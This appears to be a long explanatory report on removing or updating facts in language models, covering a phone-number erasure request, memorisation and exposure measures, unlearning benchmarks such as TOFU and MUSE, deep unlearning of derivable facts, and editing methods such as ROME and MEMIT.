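The order applied "across all platforms and domains", according to Srivastava's *Right to be forgotten*. In 2019, by contrast, the EU's highest court required Google to remove links only from the versions of its search engine for EU countries. The Delhi judgment may change, because the legal database Indian Kanoon has appealed. In August 2026, the appeal judges said that finding a judgment without a name search would take a "herculean" effort, according to the Hindustan Times' *Disabling name-based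 court record searches may pose 'herculean' challenge*. The appeal was still undecided on 30 September, when the court clarified that the directions on searches did not apply to Facebook.

The judgment does not require anyone to change an AI model. Mishra (2026), in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle*, asked lawyers what it might mean for AI models, and most thought that deleting specific information from trained models was often infeasible. Several wanted companies to prevent disclosure instead, and one also wanted them to keep auditable records and consider unlearning where feasible. A future petitioner could cite the court's description of a search engine as an "active processor of data" (The Indian Express, *Who can claim the 'right to be forgotten'?*), since a chatbot that answers questions about named people from the same web pages does at least as much processing. That argument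 has yet to be decided.

### Finding the number

Susan can help by sending the exact prompt, the full answer, the date and the name of the product. Tony McChrystal, who runs a reputation management firm, recommends this in an article for SCL because the same question can produce different wording a week later. The EDPB also suggests letting people report how a model revealed their data, so that the controller can reproduce the problem and assess unlearning techniques.

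The company should first repeat the prompt with web search, document lookup and memory switched off. If the model still gives the number over many attempts, the weights are a source. If it stops, the number probably came from search, a document or memory, though the weights may hold it too.

| Where the number may be | How to look for it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search for the digits in every common format, and for Susan's name near a number | Delete or mask the number before the next training run |
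| Weights | Compare the probability of her number with those of made-up ones | Suppress it, unlearn it or replace the model |
| Document index | Search the documents, the index entries and any cached text | Delete the document or mask the number, then rebuild the entries |
| Live web search | Check which page the chatbot used | Block the page or the number; only the website's owner can delete the page |
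| Chat memory | Search saved notes, including other users' notes | Delete the entry |
| Logs and backups | Search by account and by number | Delete them, or let them expire on a fixed schedule |

A search of the training data can miss some of a person's information. Bogen and colleagues note that deletion laws usually have a clear scope, such as everything linked to one user account, while training datasets are rarely organised by person. It can also be unclear which data belongs to Susan. If she asked an image generator's developer to remove her photographs, the developer would have to decide whether to remove family pictures and pictures where she is only in the background. Her phone number is easier to remove, because the company can mask the digits and leave the rest of the page unchanged.

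Document indexes often store each passage twice, once as text and once as an embedding, a list of numbers that lets the system find passages by meaning. Deleting only the text can leave an embedding that still points to a cached copy. Once the company has removed both, the index can no longer supply the number, and nothing else in it has to change. A document index is therefore a much better place than the weights for information that someone may later want to erase.

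Removing Susan's number from a chatbot's memory is awkward because someone else may have saved it. A neighbour might have told the chatbot to remember it, and deleting the note would change his account. According to BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT*, users can switch off memory, stop OpenAI from training on their own conversations, and delete their own chats, which should then disappear from OpenAI's systems after 30 days. None of these settings helps Susan with a number that somebody else supplied.

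### Why models memorise some numbers

By a common strict definition, a language model has memorised a passage if it reproduces the passage word for word when given the preceding text. For most facts, it is hard to tell memorisation from sensible guessing. Memorisation is easier to identify with a phone number, because most of its digits follow no pattern.

Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models memorise more and that repeated text is easier to extract. The amount that can be extracted grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Longer prompts also revealed more. Someone who pastes in the paragraph that precedes Susan's number on her employer's website may therefore get the number even if a tester who only asked for it did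 not.

Such comparisons are difficult in ordinary models because nobody controls what text they are trained on or when. Researchers at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute therefore built Hubble, an open collection of more than 20 models. GeekWeek's *Ciągła nauka. Czy można zmusić sztuczną inteligencję, by o czymś zapomniała?*, a Polish news report, describes how the researchers trained some models with planted texts and control models without them. The planted texts included fictional biographies and chat logs, which stood in for private data, and passages from Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg. The project used 200,000 hours of computing time.

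The main Hubble models have 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues report that the risk of memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the dataset. A model memorises a password that appears once better when the dataset is small than when it is large. They also planted texts at different stages of training and found that a model can forget material that it saw only early in training.

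The team found no reliable way to prevent memorisation, GeekWeek reports, but confirmed that models are much more likely to memorise text from the end of training. Robin Jia, one of the researchers, sees this as both useful and risky, because developers deliberately put their most valuable text last so that the model learns it well. To handle Susan's request, the company should therefore look first at recent fine-tuning data, such as customer conversations. If her number appeared only once, early in a very large dataset, the weights may hold no measurable trace of it.

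### Measuring exposure

Exposure is a measure of how strongly a model prefers a secret to other candidates of the same form. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Secret Sharer*, in which they also recovered credit card and social security numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron. It is defined as

$$\text{exposure}(s)=\log_2 N-\log_2\text{rank}(s)$$

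where $s$ is the secret, $N$ is the number of candidates, and $\text{rank}(s)$ is the secret's position when the candidates are sorted from most to least probable. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the number of candidates ranked at or above the secret.

Suppose the company ranks Susan's number among 1,000,000 possible numbers. If it ranks first, its exposure is $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits. If it ranks 500,000th, its exposure is 1 bit. The target is the exposure of a number that the model never saw, which is equally likely to have any rank. Half of all such numbers have an exposure of at least 1 bit, and the average is about 1.4 bits.

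A number the model never saw in training has about a $2^{-k}$ chance of reaching an exposure of $k$ bits or more, so about one such number in a thousand would reach 10 bits by chance, and about one in a million would reach 20. The smaller test described earlier, with 999 made-up numbers, can measure at most about 10 bits. That is enough to detect strong memorisation, but not to distinguish a number that ranks first among a thousand from one that ranks first among a million.

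Exposure detects excessive unlearning poorly. If Susan's number falls into the last ten places out of a million, its exposure is practically zero, which looks excellent. But a number that wasn't in the training data would land there only once in 100,000 cases, so the low rank could reveal the deletion. The evaluator therefore has to check the rank too.

A chat user can't always get a number that has high exposure. The whole number may have a tiny probability even if it is more probable than every alternative, and the chatbot may refuse to answer. But someone who has the weights can score each candidate and choose the most probable one.

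### Membership inference

The simplest way to infer whether a document was in a model's training data is to measure the model's loss on it, since models usually predict text they were trained on better than similar text they weren't. Min-K% Prob, a widely used variant, uses only the document's least probable tokens, because a document that wasn't in the training data is likely to contain at least a few words to which the model assigns low probability.

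The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks that a controller might test. This attack tries to detect whether a model trained on a particular document, but Susan wants to know whether the model learned her number. It may have trained on her employer's web page without memorising the number, or it may have learned the number from another page. Even a strong result may be a false alarm, and Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the accuser can't work out how often false alarms would occur, because that would require a version of the model trained without the document. They accept evidence from getting the model to reproduce the data, or from planting random text in advance and testing for it. Susan's saved answer, which contains all ten digits, is evidence of the first kind.

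### Choosing what to change

The reason for the request affects the choice. If Susan objects that the company trained on her data without her consent, Bogen and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs might not address her complaint at all. If strangers keep calling her, the company should first change what the chatbot tells them.

Suppression is the quickest method, and it appears to be what providers offer. OpenAI's privacy portal offers an option called "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses", and applicants typically verify their identity with an official document or a second login step, BGR reports. McChrystal says this process suppresses the information rather than correcting the underlying material. With other providers, he says, a complaint often leads to a temporary block on a particular phrasing or to a polite acknowledgement, and a new prompt may bring the claim back.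 He bases this on his clients' experience and gives no figures, and an outsider can't see everything a provider does, but his account is consistent with what providers can do with little effort.

His warning about rephrasing applies less to a phone number than to a false story, because a filter can check every string of digits in the chatbot's output, whatever the question. It would still miss a number written out in words or split between two messages unless the company had designed it to catch these cases. The filter also needs a record of what to block. Ordinary hashing, which converts the number into a fixed code, gives this record little protection, because an attacker could hash all ten million numbers in the area code and find the match. The company can instead use a hash that depends on a secret key and store the key separately.

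Post-training unlearning changes the weights, but takes more work and can go wrong in more ways. The forget set would contain the passages that link Susan to her number, and the retain set would include her colleagues' public details, so that the company can see whether the model confuses or loses them. Training should stop when the exposure of her number reaches the level for comparable people. For a chatbot with closed weights and a good filter, removing one number may not justify the risk of damaging the model. The case for unlearning is much stronger if the company is about to publish the weights, because the filter won't go with them.

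The most dependable choice for a future model is to leave the private facts out of its next training run. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses in training data with fake ones where the details don't matter to the model's purpose. Phone numbers can be replaced too, preferably with numbers reserved for fiction, so that the replacement doesn't belong to a stranger. The company also has to filter newly collected data, or the next web crawl will bring the number back. Shard retraining would guarantee the removal of listed records, but few large language models were built for it.

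In most cases, the company would probably start with the filter and clean the document index at the same time, then mask the number before it trains the next model. This leaves the current weights unchanged for months. Whether that delay is lawful depends on whether those weights contain Susan's personal data, which is unsettled.

### What TOFU and MUSE measured

The two benchmarks that shaped research on this problem both date from 2024. Maini, Feng and colleagues built TOFU around invented authors so that they could train a model that had never learned the facts. For each question, the benchmark computes a truth ratio:

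$$R=\frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

with the probabilities adjusted for the length of the answers. A low ratio means that the model prefers the truth. The p-value that Zhang and colleagues used to judge NPO comes from comparing these ratios between the unlearned and retrained models. TOFU measures collateral damage separately, with questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

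None of the baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried unlearned effectively. NPO later did much better, and in *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported even higher scores for SimNPO when removing 5% or 10% of the authors. But TOFU is easier than Susan's case in two ways, because all the texts about each author are listed and no stray copies exist elsewhere in the data. It may be harder in another way, since the model learns the authors at the very end of its training, and the Hubble results suggest that memorisation is strongest then.

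MUSE, by Shi, Lee and colleagues, tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model still reproduces the text, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an attacker can tell that the text was in the training data. It also measures how much the model's other abilities decline, and how well a method works with larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

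The privacy test uses Min-K% Prob to compare forgotten texts with texts the model never saw. Let AUC be the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. Privacy leakage is then

$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The retrained model's AUC is 0.5 if its outputs don't distinguish the two groups. If the unlearned model's AUC is 0.1, its leakage is −80% and the forgotten texts still look like training data. If its AUC is 0.95, its leakage is +90% and the forgotten texts look abnormally unfamiliar. Either result reveals the deletion, so the target is zero leakage.

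Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights. Most methods reduced, to some extent, how much of the text the models reproduced and how much knowledge of its content they retained, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. Many also damaged the models' general abilities. Fan and colleagues later reported that, on the news articles, leakage was much closer to zero with SimNPO than with NPO. However, the SimNPO model still retained more knowledge of the content it was meant to forget than a retrained model did, and it lost some general ability.

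The damage accumulated as the methods processed one forget set after another, and companies receive erasure requests in the same way. This is consistent with the earlier finding that unlearning a fixed set of sequences in small portions works better than unlearning them all at once, because a company's total keeps growing. A company could collect requests and process them together, but a legal deadline of about a month limits how long it can wait. California's privacy law allows 45 days, with a possible extension to 90.

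### Closing the request

Before replying, the company should test both the whole product and the model. Testers try the product with web search and memory switched on, since that is how customers use it. They use the same range of questions and jailbreaks as in any test of chat access, and add her employer's name and the text that preceded the number online. They then measure exposure in the model without the filter. If the company has used unlearning to remove the number, they also run a relearning test to see how easily it comes back.

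The EDPB asks regulators to check who tested a model, when, how and how extensively, and what the results were. It warns that passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks the test covered. If a company claims its model is anonymous but the regulator can't confirm that the company took effective measures, the regulator may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The record should therefore list the stores searched, the action taken in each, the model version and the tests, without repeating Susan's number.

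The company could honestly tell Susan that it has deleted her number from its document index and training files, that its chatbot now blocks the number, that the current model's weights may still contain it, and that it will train the next model without it. The statement "We have erased your data" would be false unless the company had also dealt with the weights or had good evidence that they never contained the number.

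A company can realistically expect very good protection for a phone number against someone who only has access to the chatbot. A well-built filter catches the digits in any ordinary form, and once the number is removed from the company's data stores, the model's weights are the only remaining source. Protection is weaker for facts without a fixed form, such as an illness or an old accusation, because a filter has to recognise them in any wording. The model might also infer them from patterns it learned about similar people. California's regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile.

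Someone who holds the weights can remove the filter, rank every possible number and train the model further. Ideally, unlearning would leave the private number ranked like one the model never saw, even after relearning. That may be possible for a number the model barely memorised, but no current method guarantees it for a large language model, and relearning tests give little reason to expect it for a number that appeared on many pages. An attacker with a model trained without the number would have to guess it, unless they had kept a copy of the old weights.

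## Rare facts, well-known facts and facts that follow from others

Susan's phone number is close to an ideal target for unlearning because it appears on few pages and no other fact implies it. A fact is rare if the model learned it from little text, and isolated if it can't be inferred from other facts the model learned. A fact can be rare without being isolated. For example, the name of an obscure man's mother might appear on a single web page and still follow from two other facts about his family. Even people who expect little from unlearning often accept that it suits rare facts and little-known people, but this view doesn't distinguish rarity from isolation.

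### How frequency affects unlearning

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) ran two experiments on how the frequency of facts in the training data affects unlearning. In the first, they invented 10,000 people, wrote biographies of them and trained small models from scratch on the text. The biographies of one group appeared ten times as often as those of the others, in varied wording. They also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about either the frequent or the infrequent group.

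In the smallest model, gradient ascent pushed the score on questions about people's employers below 20% for both the frequent and infrequent groups, so the questions showed no clear effect of frequency. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography and let it complete the sentence, it scored about 20 percentage points higher on the frequent group. SimNPO produced a similar gap. Training the model to reply "I don't know" produced no such gap because it left almost everything in place, with completion scores of at least 98% for both groups.

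As size increased from 20 million to 210 million weights, the models still stopped answering the questions but completed more of the biographies correctly, so more of the information remained in the larger models. These models are tiny, so the trend is weak evidence about current ones. "Infrequent" is also relative, because training went through the data 100 times and even the infrequent biographies appeared about 100 times each.

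The second experiment used real facts and OLMo-7B, a model whose training data are public. Krishnan and colleagues collected facts about capitals, authors and other subjects, and counted how often the two names in each fact appeared close together in the training data. A typical frequent fact occurred at least 100 times as often as a typical infrequent one. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot the infrequent facts faster and more completely. With frequent facts, it sometimes failed reworded questions, but in those cases it still scored at least 99% on a true-or-false version of the same questions.

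One result points the other way, though it concerns how well connected a fact is, not how often it occurs. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, mapped which names occur together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators. They scored questions higher if they mentioned more names, and names closer to the central figures. Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent with a retain term, the correlation turned negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, in all eight combinations of subject and model. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights, so each unlearning step against one also damages the others. The effect is small, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation, but it fits the wide damage that gradient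 ascent does elsewhere.

A low frequency makes unlearning easier without making it reliable. Kaleem's relearning test recovered some facts even though nothing else implied them.

### The argument from connected facts

Suppose a developer wants to delete fact C from a model that also contains facts A and B, which together imply C. If the developer deletes only C, anyone who can combine A and B can still work out C.

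Each premise can be false. The model may not have learned A or B well enough to produce it when asked, and the implication may be only probable. For example, a man's wife is usually the mother of his children, but she may be their stepmother.

The facts can be combined more often than it first appears, because either the user or the model can do it. A user can ask for A and B in separate conversations and work out C if the inference is easy, and the model may make the inference if it is hard. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on documents that gave only the distances between an unidentified city and several known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning, even though no single document contained the answer. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models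 and with more complicated patterns.

*ShadowBench* (2026) reports that a version of NPO stopped Qwen3-8B from recalling facts directly but left associations from which the facts could be deduced. After unlearning, the model did not consistently score lower on lesser-known targets than on well-known ones. On the benchmark's technology questions, it scored 90% for lesser-known targets and 64.9% for well-known ones, but on sport questions it scored 60% for lesser-known targets and 79% for well-known ones.

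If the argument holds, the developer has three options besides giving up. One is to delete A or B along with C. This works against both kinds of reasoner, but the model loses a fact it was supposed to keep, and the developer must also delete at least one fact from every other set from which C can be inferred.

Another option is to disable the model's ability to draw inferences, but a model that couldn't combine two facts would be useless for most purposes, and a user could still combine the facts themselves.

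The developer could also train the model to reason normally except when the conclusion is C. Models do learn arbitrary exceptions, such as irregular verbs, when they see enough examples. The usual objection is that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so the exception would be either so shallow that a new wording gets round it or so broad that it damages other reasoning. The harder problem is that this option also leaves A and B in the model, so it helps only when the user couldn't have drawn the conclusion alone.

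### Making one family relationship underivable

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines deep unlearning as removing a target fact so that it can no longer be derived from the facts that remain. In the paper's example, the target is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". A model that has lost only this fact can still derive it from "Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross" and "Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross". The smallest deletion that prevents this is the target and either one of the other two facts.

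The number of deletions grows as the model knows more about the family. Suppose it also knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, that Wyatt has a sister called Nora, and that Nora is Camila's child. The target now follows in three ways:

- from the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila;
- from Wyatt's father being Xavier and Camila's husband being Xavier;
- from Wyatt's sister being Nora and Camila's child being Nora.

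The developer has to delete the target, the fact about Wyatt's mother, and one fact from each of the two pairs. That gives four smallest sets:

| Set | Deleted besides the target and "Wyatt's mother is Camila" | What the model still knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wyatt's father; Wyatt's sister | Camila is married to Xavier and has a child, Nora |
| 2 | Wyatt's father; Camila's child Nora | Camila is married to Xavier; Wyatt's sister is Nora |
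| 3 | Camila's husband; Wyatt's sister | Wyatt's father is Xavier; Camila has a child, Nora |
| 4 | Camila's husband; Camila's child Nora | Wyatt's father is Xavier and his sister is Nora |

Hiding one relationship therefore takes four deletions out of six facts. The frequency effect helps in choosing among the possible sets of deletions. If newspapers have often reported Camila's marriage, the first two sets are better because they don't require deleting it. Even then, a user might guess from the surname that Wyatt Ross is Xavier Ross's son, and rules about family relationships don't cover such clues.

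In general, let $K$ be the facts the model knows, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed, and $R$ the rules of inference. The method has deeply unlearned the target $k$ if

$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\;R)$$

where $\Omega$ is everything that follows from the remaining facts by the rules, including those facts themselves. Wu and colleagues measure progress with a quantity they call recall:

$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

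Here $U^*$ ranges over the smallest sets, meaning those from which no fact can be left out. If a method removed the target, Wyatt's mother and Wyatt's father, its recall would be 75%, because those are three of the four facts in set 1. But the model could still derive the target through Nora. Any recall below 100% means that at least one derivation still works.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on 400 family relationships and 300 other facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deriving one relationship from another. They then tried to unlearn 55 relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove just the target relationship without much damage. Deep unlearning, which also stops the target from being derived from other facts, was much harder because a single relationship could require more than ten deletions. No method reached 80% recall while keeping 80%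 of the other facts. The best result at that recall was 77%, from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which lost about 160 other facts to hide one relationship imperfectly. Unlearning damaged other family relationships more than birthplaces and jobs.

The larger models did better in this test, whereas in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment larger models retained more hidden knowledge. The findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues counted a fact as gone when the model failed a question about it, so suppressing the fact would have counted as success.

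### Cutting derivations in a large model

Developers have no complete list of the facts in a real model. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, therefore search for the supporting facts by questioning the model and by reading related names from its activations. They then compute a minimum cut, which is the set of facts that breaks every derivation found with the lowest total penalty. Removing a fact carries a higher penalty if the model holds it with more confidence.

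They tested this on facts about Harry Potter characters in two models with about 30 billion weights. For example, one can derive that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because they have the same parents. For each model, they chose the 100 facts with the most known derivations. The table gives their results for NPO with a retain term. A score of 0 means the derivations are as strong as before, and 1 means every derivation has lost at least one of its facts. The other columns give the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

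| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5-27B: derivations weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | Gemma4-31B: derivations weakened | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut broke most of the derivations, with moderate drawbacks. It worked less well on Gemma, perhaps because a developer can't cut derivations that the search misses, and the search found only about half as many there as the researchers found with a reference map of the books. The method also worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, the average score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

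The score measures whether the supporting facts survived. Wang and colleagues did not use it to test whether the model could still work out the target. Wider damage can also raise the score, since removing the targets alone weakened the derivations considerably.

### Harry Potter

Harry Potter is a very different target from Susan's phone number, because millions of pages discuss the books and the characters' relationships can be inferred from one another. Eldan and Russinovich chose it in 2023 for one of the first attempts to remove a whole subject from a language model.

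They first trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more likely to produce words specific to them. Comparing the copy with the original showed which words those were. In the form that Wu and colleagues give, the scores for the next token become

$$P_{\text{original}}-\alpha\,\max\big(P_{\text{copy}}-P_{\text{original}},\,0\big)$$

If the original gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives it 0.9, the word's score falls to 0.3 with $\alpha=1$. Words that are no more likely in the copy keep their old scores, so a more generic continuation can score highest. Eldan and Russinovich also replaced distinctive names in the text with ordinary ones, and fine-tuned the original model to predict the generic continuations. They reported that about one hour of this training on one graphics processor erased Llama 2 7B's ability to recall the books' content, with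 almost no effect on its results on general tests.

Later tests suggest that much of this was suppression. Shah and colleagues applied the method to four models and found that well-connected facts were still the easiest to recall, though the correlation had weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33. They then reworded questions that mentioned few connected names to include more, for example by replacing a pronoun with a minor character's name. Correct answers rose from 11% to 69%, averaged over the Harry Potter and senator questions. Some of that rise may come from hints in the extra names, but a model that had lost the facts could hardly have used those hints so well.

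The formula also did poorly in Wu and colleagues' family test, where the models kept only 7% to 21% of the other facts at a recall of 80%. However, Wu and colleagues applied the formula while the model was generating answers, without the fine-tuning, so their result is stronger evidence against the formula than against the complete method.

### The Challenger disaster

Famous books and invented authors are both poor guides to ordinary unlearning requests. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) therefore introduced a set of less prominent real facts, which models learn during their original training. It counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every paraphrase of the question. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to four topics whose neighbouring facts the model should keep: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's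 illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

Each topic has 25 facts, and three kinds of question test each fact. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question leaves out the name and asks how many seconds into the flight the January 1986 disaster occurred.

The table shows the share of Challenger facts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still revealed after unlearning. The researchers unlearned with direct questions only for the first three columns of figures, then added reverse questions and a wider range of facts to keep for the last. They also developed JensUn++, the method in the bottom row, which trains the model to refuse even after it has begun to give the answer.

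| Method | Direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reverse questions | Any question, after fuller training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 12% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

After RMU, the model had mostly learned to react to the name, treating every capitalised "Challenger" as part of the topic but not "challenger" in lower case. This failure differs from the one in the family tree. Nobody can derive 73 seconds from the date of the disaster, so a model that answers the indirect question must still have the number.

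Unlearning with direct questions also damaged the model's knowledge of the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. The original model answered 44% of these closely related questions correctly, but after unlearning it answered at most 16%, whichever method was used. The wider training data reduced this damage. When Peleg and colleagues used it to unlearn all four topics in turn, JensUn++ left 3% of the target facts recoverable and lowered the score on the most closely related questions only from 44% to 38.7%. NPO left 29% of the target facts recoverable and lowered the score to 24%.

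These results weaken the assumption that models can't learn precise exceptions. A small model learned to discuss the shuttle but not its destruction, and the exception carried over to indirect questions, other languages and jailbreaks that were not in the training. But the training covered only 100 facts and needed carefully written examples of both what to answer and what to refuse. Teaching a model to refuse also suppresses a fact rather than removing it. JensUn++ leaked the least after further training on the facts to be kept, but it would be harder to pass a test that retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and checks whether it recovers the others.

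### Screening a request

A developer can judge whether a fact suits unlearning by asking three questions before choosing a method.

1. How often does the fact occur in the training data? The developer should count passages that mention both the subject and the answer, including under other names. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from their training data, counts mentions of entities because searching for exact strings gives less accurate estimates. No study has established a cut-off. Krishnan and colleagues compared groups that differed by a factor of 100, so a rough count is enough.
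2. How many other facts imply it? Derivations that share no facts each add at least one deletion. If the supporting facts are themselves well known, or users need them, the developer should not expect to make the target underivable.
3. Could the user supply the fact, or the premise that unlearning removed? If the user can look it up and paste it into the prompt, unlearning won't keep it from them. It may still serve another purpose, such as complying with an erasure request.

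| Fact | Frequency | Facts that imply it | Could the user supply it? | Prospects for unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan's phone number | A few pages | None | Not usually | Good, subject to a relearning test |
| The name of Wyatt's mother | A few pages | Several family relationships | A relative could | Fair, if the supporting facts can go too |
| How long Challenger flew | Many pages | Few | Yes, from an encyclopaedia | Suppression at best |
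| The capital of France | Vast numbers of pages | Very many | Yes | Very poor |

If an unlearning request fails, the developer can change it according to how common the fact is and how easily it follows from others. If the fact is common but doesn't follow from others, the developer can aim to suppress it and test the suppression with indirect and reverse questions. If it is rare but easy to derive, the forget set has to include enough supporting facts to block every known way to derive it, and whoever made the request should agree beforehand to lose those facts.

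## Replacing outdated facts

The name of Britain's prime minister is nearly as well known as the capital of France and linked to nearly as many other facts, so it would be a very poor target for unlearning. Updating it is a different task. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026, according to WXXI News' *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026), and a model trained before then will probably still name Starmer. The developer knows what the model should say instead. Nobody gains anything by extracting Starmer's name from a chatbot, so jailbreaks and relearning tests hardly matter. The model should also keep the old fact, with an end date, because Starmer was prime minister until that day.

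### What has to change with the name

Researchers usually test whether an edited model gives the new answer, gives it when the question is reworded, and keeps unrelated facts unchanged. Replacing an outdated fact also requires the model to update facts that depend on the new answer and to keep the correct dates for the old one.

| Condition | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New answer | Who is the UK's prime minister? | Andy Burnham |
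| Reworded questions | Who heads the British government? | Andy Burnham |
| | What office does Andy Burnham hold? | Prime minister |
| Unrelated facts | Who is the British monarch? | Charles III |
| | Which party governs the UK? | Labour |
| Consequences | Who was the last prime minister? | Keir Starmer |
| | Which city region did the prime minister once run as mayor? | Greater Manchester |
| | How many prime ministers has the UK had in the past decade? | Seven |
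| Dated history | Who was prime minister in 2025? | Keir Starmer |
| | Who led Labour to victory in the 2024 election? | Keir Starmer |

Some related facts need separate updates. Burnham became Labour leader on the Friday before he became prime minister, so for three days the party leader and the prime minister were different people. He had also returned to Parliament in June, which a model can't infer from his new job alone. A model might also wrongly infer that Labour had won another general election, when the party had only replaced its leader.

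*History Matters* (2023) gives every fact a start and end date. Replacing Starmer with Burnham then means adding an end date to Starmer's record and creating a new record for Burnham. The tests include questions about former office-holders and about particular years.

### How ROME and MEMIT edit a fact

Most research on editing has tried to change one fact directly in the weights. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, in which a matrix of weights $W$ turns one list of numbers into another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats this matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to another type of network and summarises the procedure. For the change of prime minister, it would go as follows:

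1. Choose a layer. Causal tracing, which measures how much each internal state affects the answer, usually points to feed-forward networks in the early or middle layers.
2. Find the key. Give the model "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" and record the input to $W$ at the last token of the subject, "Kingdom". This list of numbers is the key $k$.
3. Find the value. Hold the weights fixed and use gradient descent to adjust the output of $W$ at that token until the model continues with "Andy Burnham". This output is the value $v$.
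4. Change the matrix so that it returns $v$ for $k$ and changes as little as possible for other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\Delta=\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change to $W$, and $C$ summarises the keys that the model produces on ordinary text. Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k$ gives $v-Wk$, which is the correction needed. For any other key $k'$, the output changes by the same correction times $k^\top C^{-1}k'/k^\top C^{-1}k$. If this fraction is 0.02, the edit barely changes the output for that key. But a question about the UK's monarch or currency also contains "Kingdom" and can produce a key close to $k$, so the edit is most likely to damage other facts about the same subject.

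MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends this to many facts at once. It collects the new keys and values as the columns of two matrices, $K$ and $V$, and spreads the correction over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to each layer as

$$\Delta=(V-WK)K^\top(C+KK^\top)^{-1}$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME stores the new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT balances errors on new facts against changes to old ones. With a single fact, MEMIT moves the output a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to the new value, where $s=k^\top C^{-1}k$. If $s$ is 9, the output moves 90% of the way. This compromise let MEMIT handle about 100 times as many edits as other methods of the time.

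Both methods edit a fact in one direction only. After the edit above, the model may name Burnham when asked who the prime minister is but still describe him as a mayor when asked who Burnham is, because the second question uses a different key, the one for "Burnham". Correcting this takes a second edit.

Edits also tend to change a model's answers about the past. *PRISM Edit* (2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that Donald Trump is the US president and then names him for 2023 as well. Its experiments suggest that early layers look up the subject in the same way whatever the date, and later layers adjust the result to fit the year, so an edit to the early layers changes the answer for every year. The paper reports that its own method, which accounts for this, achieved the best overall results on a benchmark of 22,708 dated records.

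### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that depend on it. For example, if Lionel Messi changes teams, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change too. The paper calls the set of facts that must change with an edit the edit's ripple effect. Its tests cover logical consequences, combinations with other facts, and other names for the same subject. They also check whether unrelated facts stay the same.

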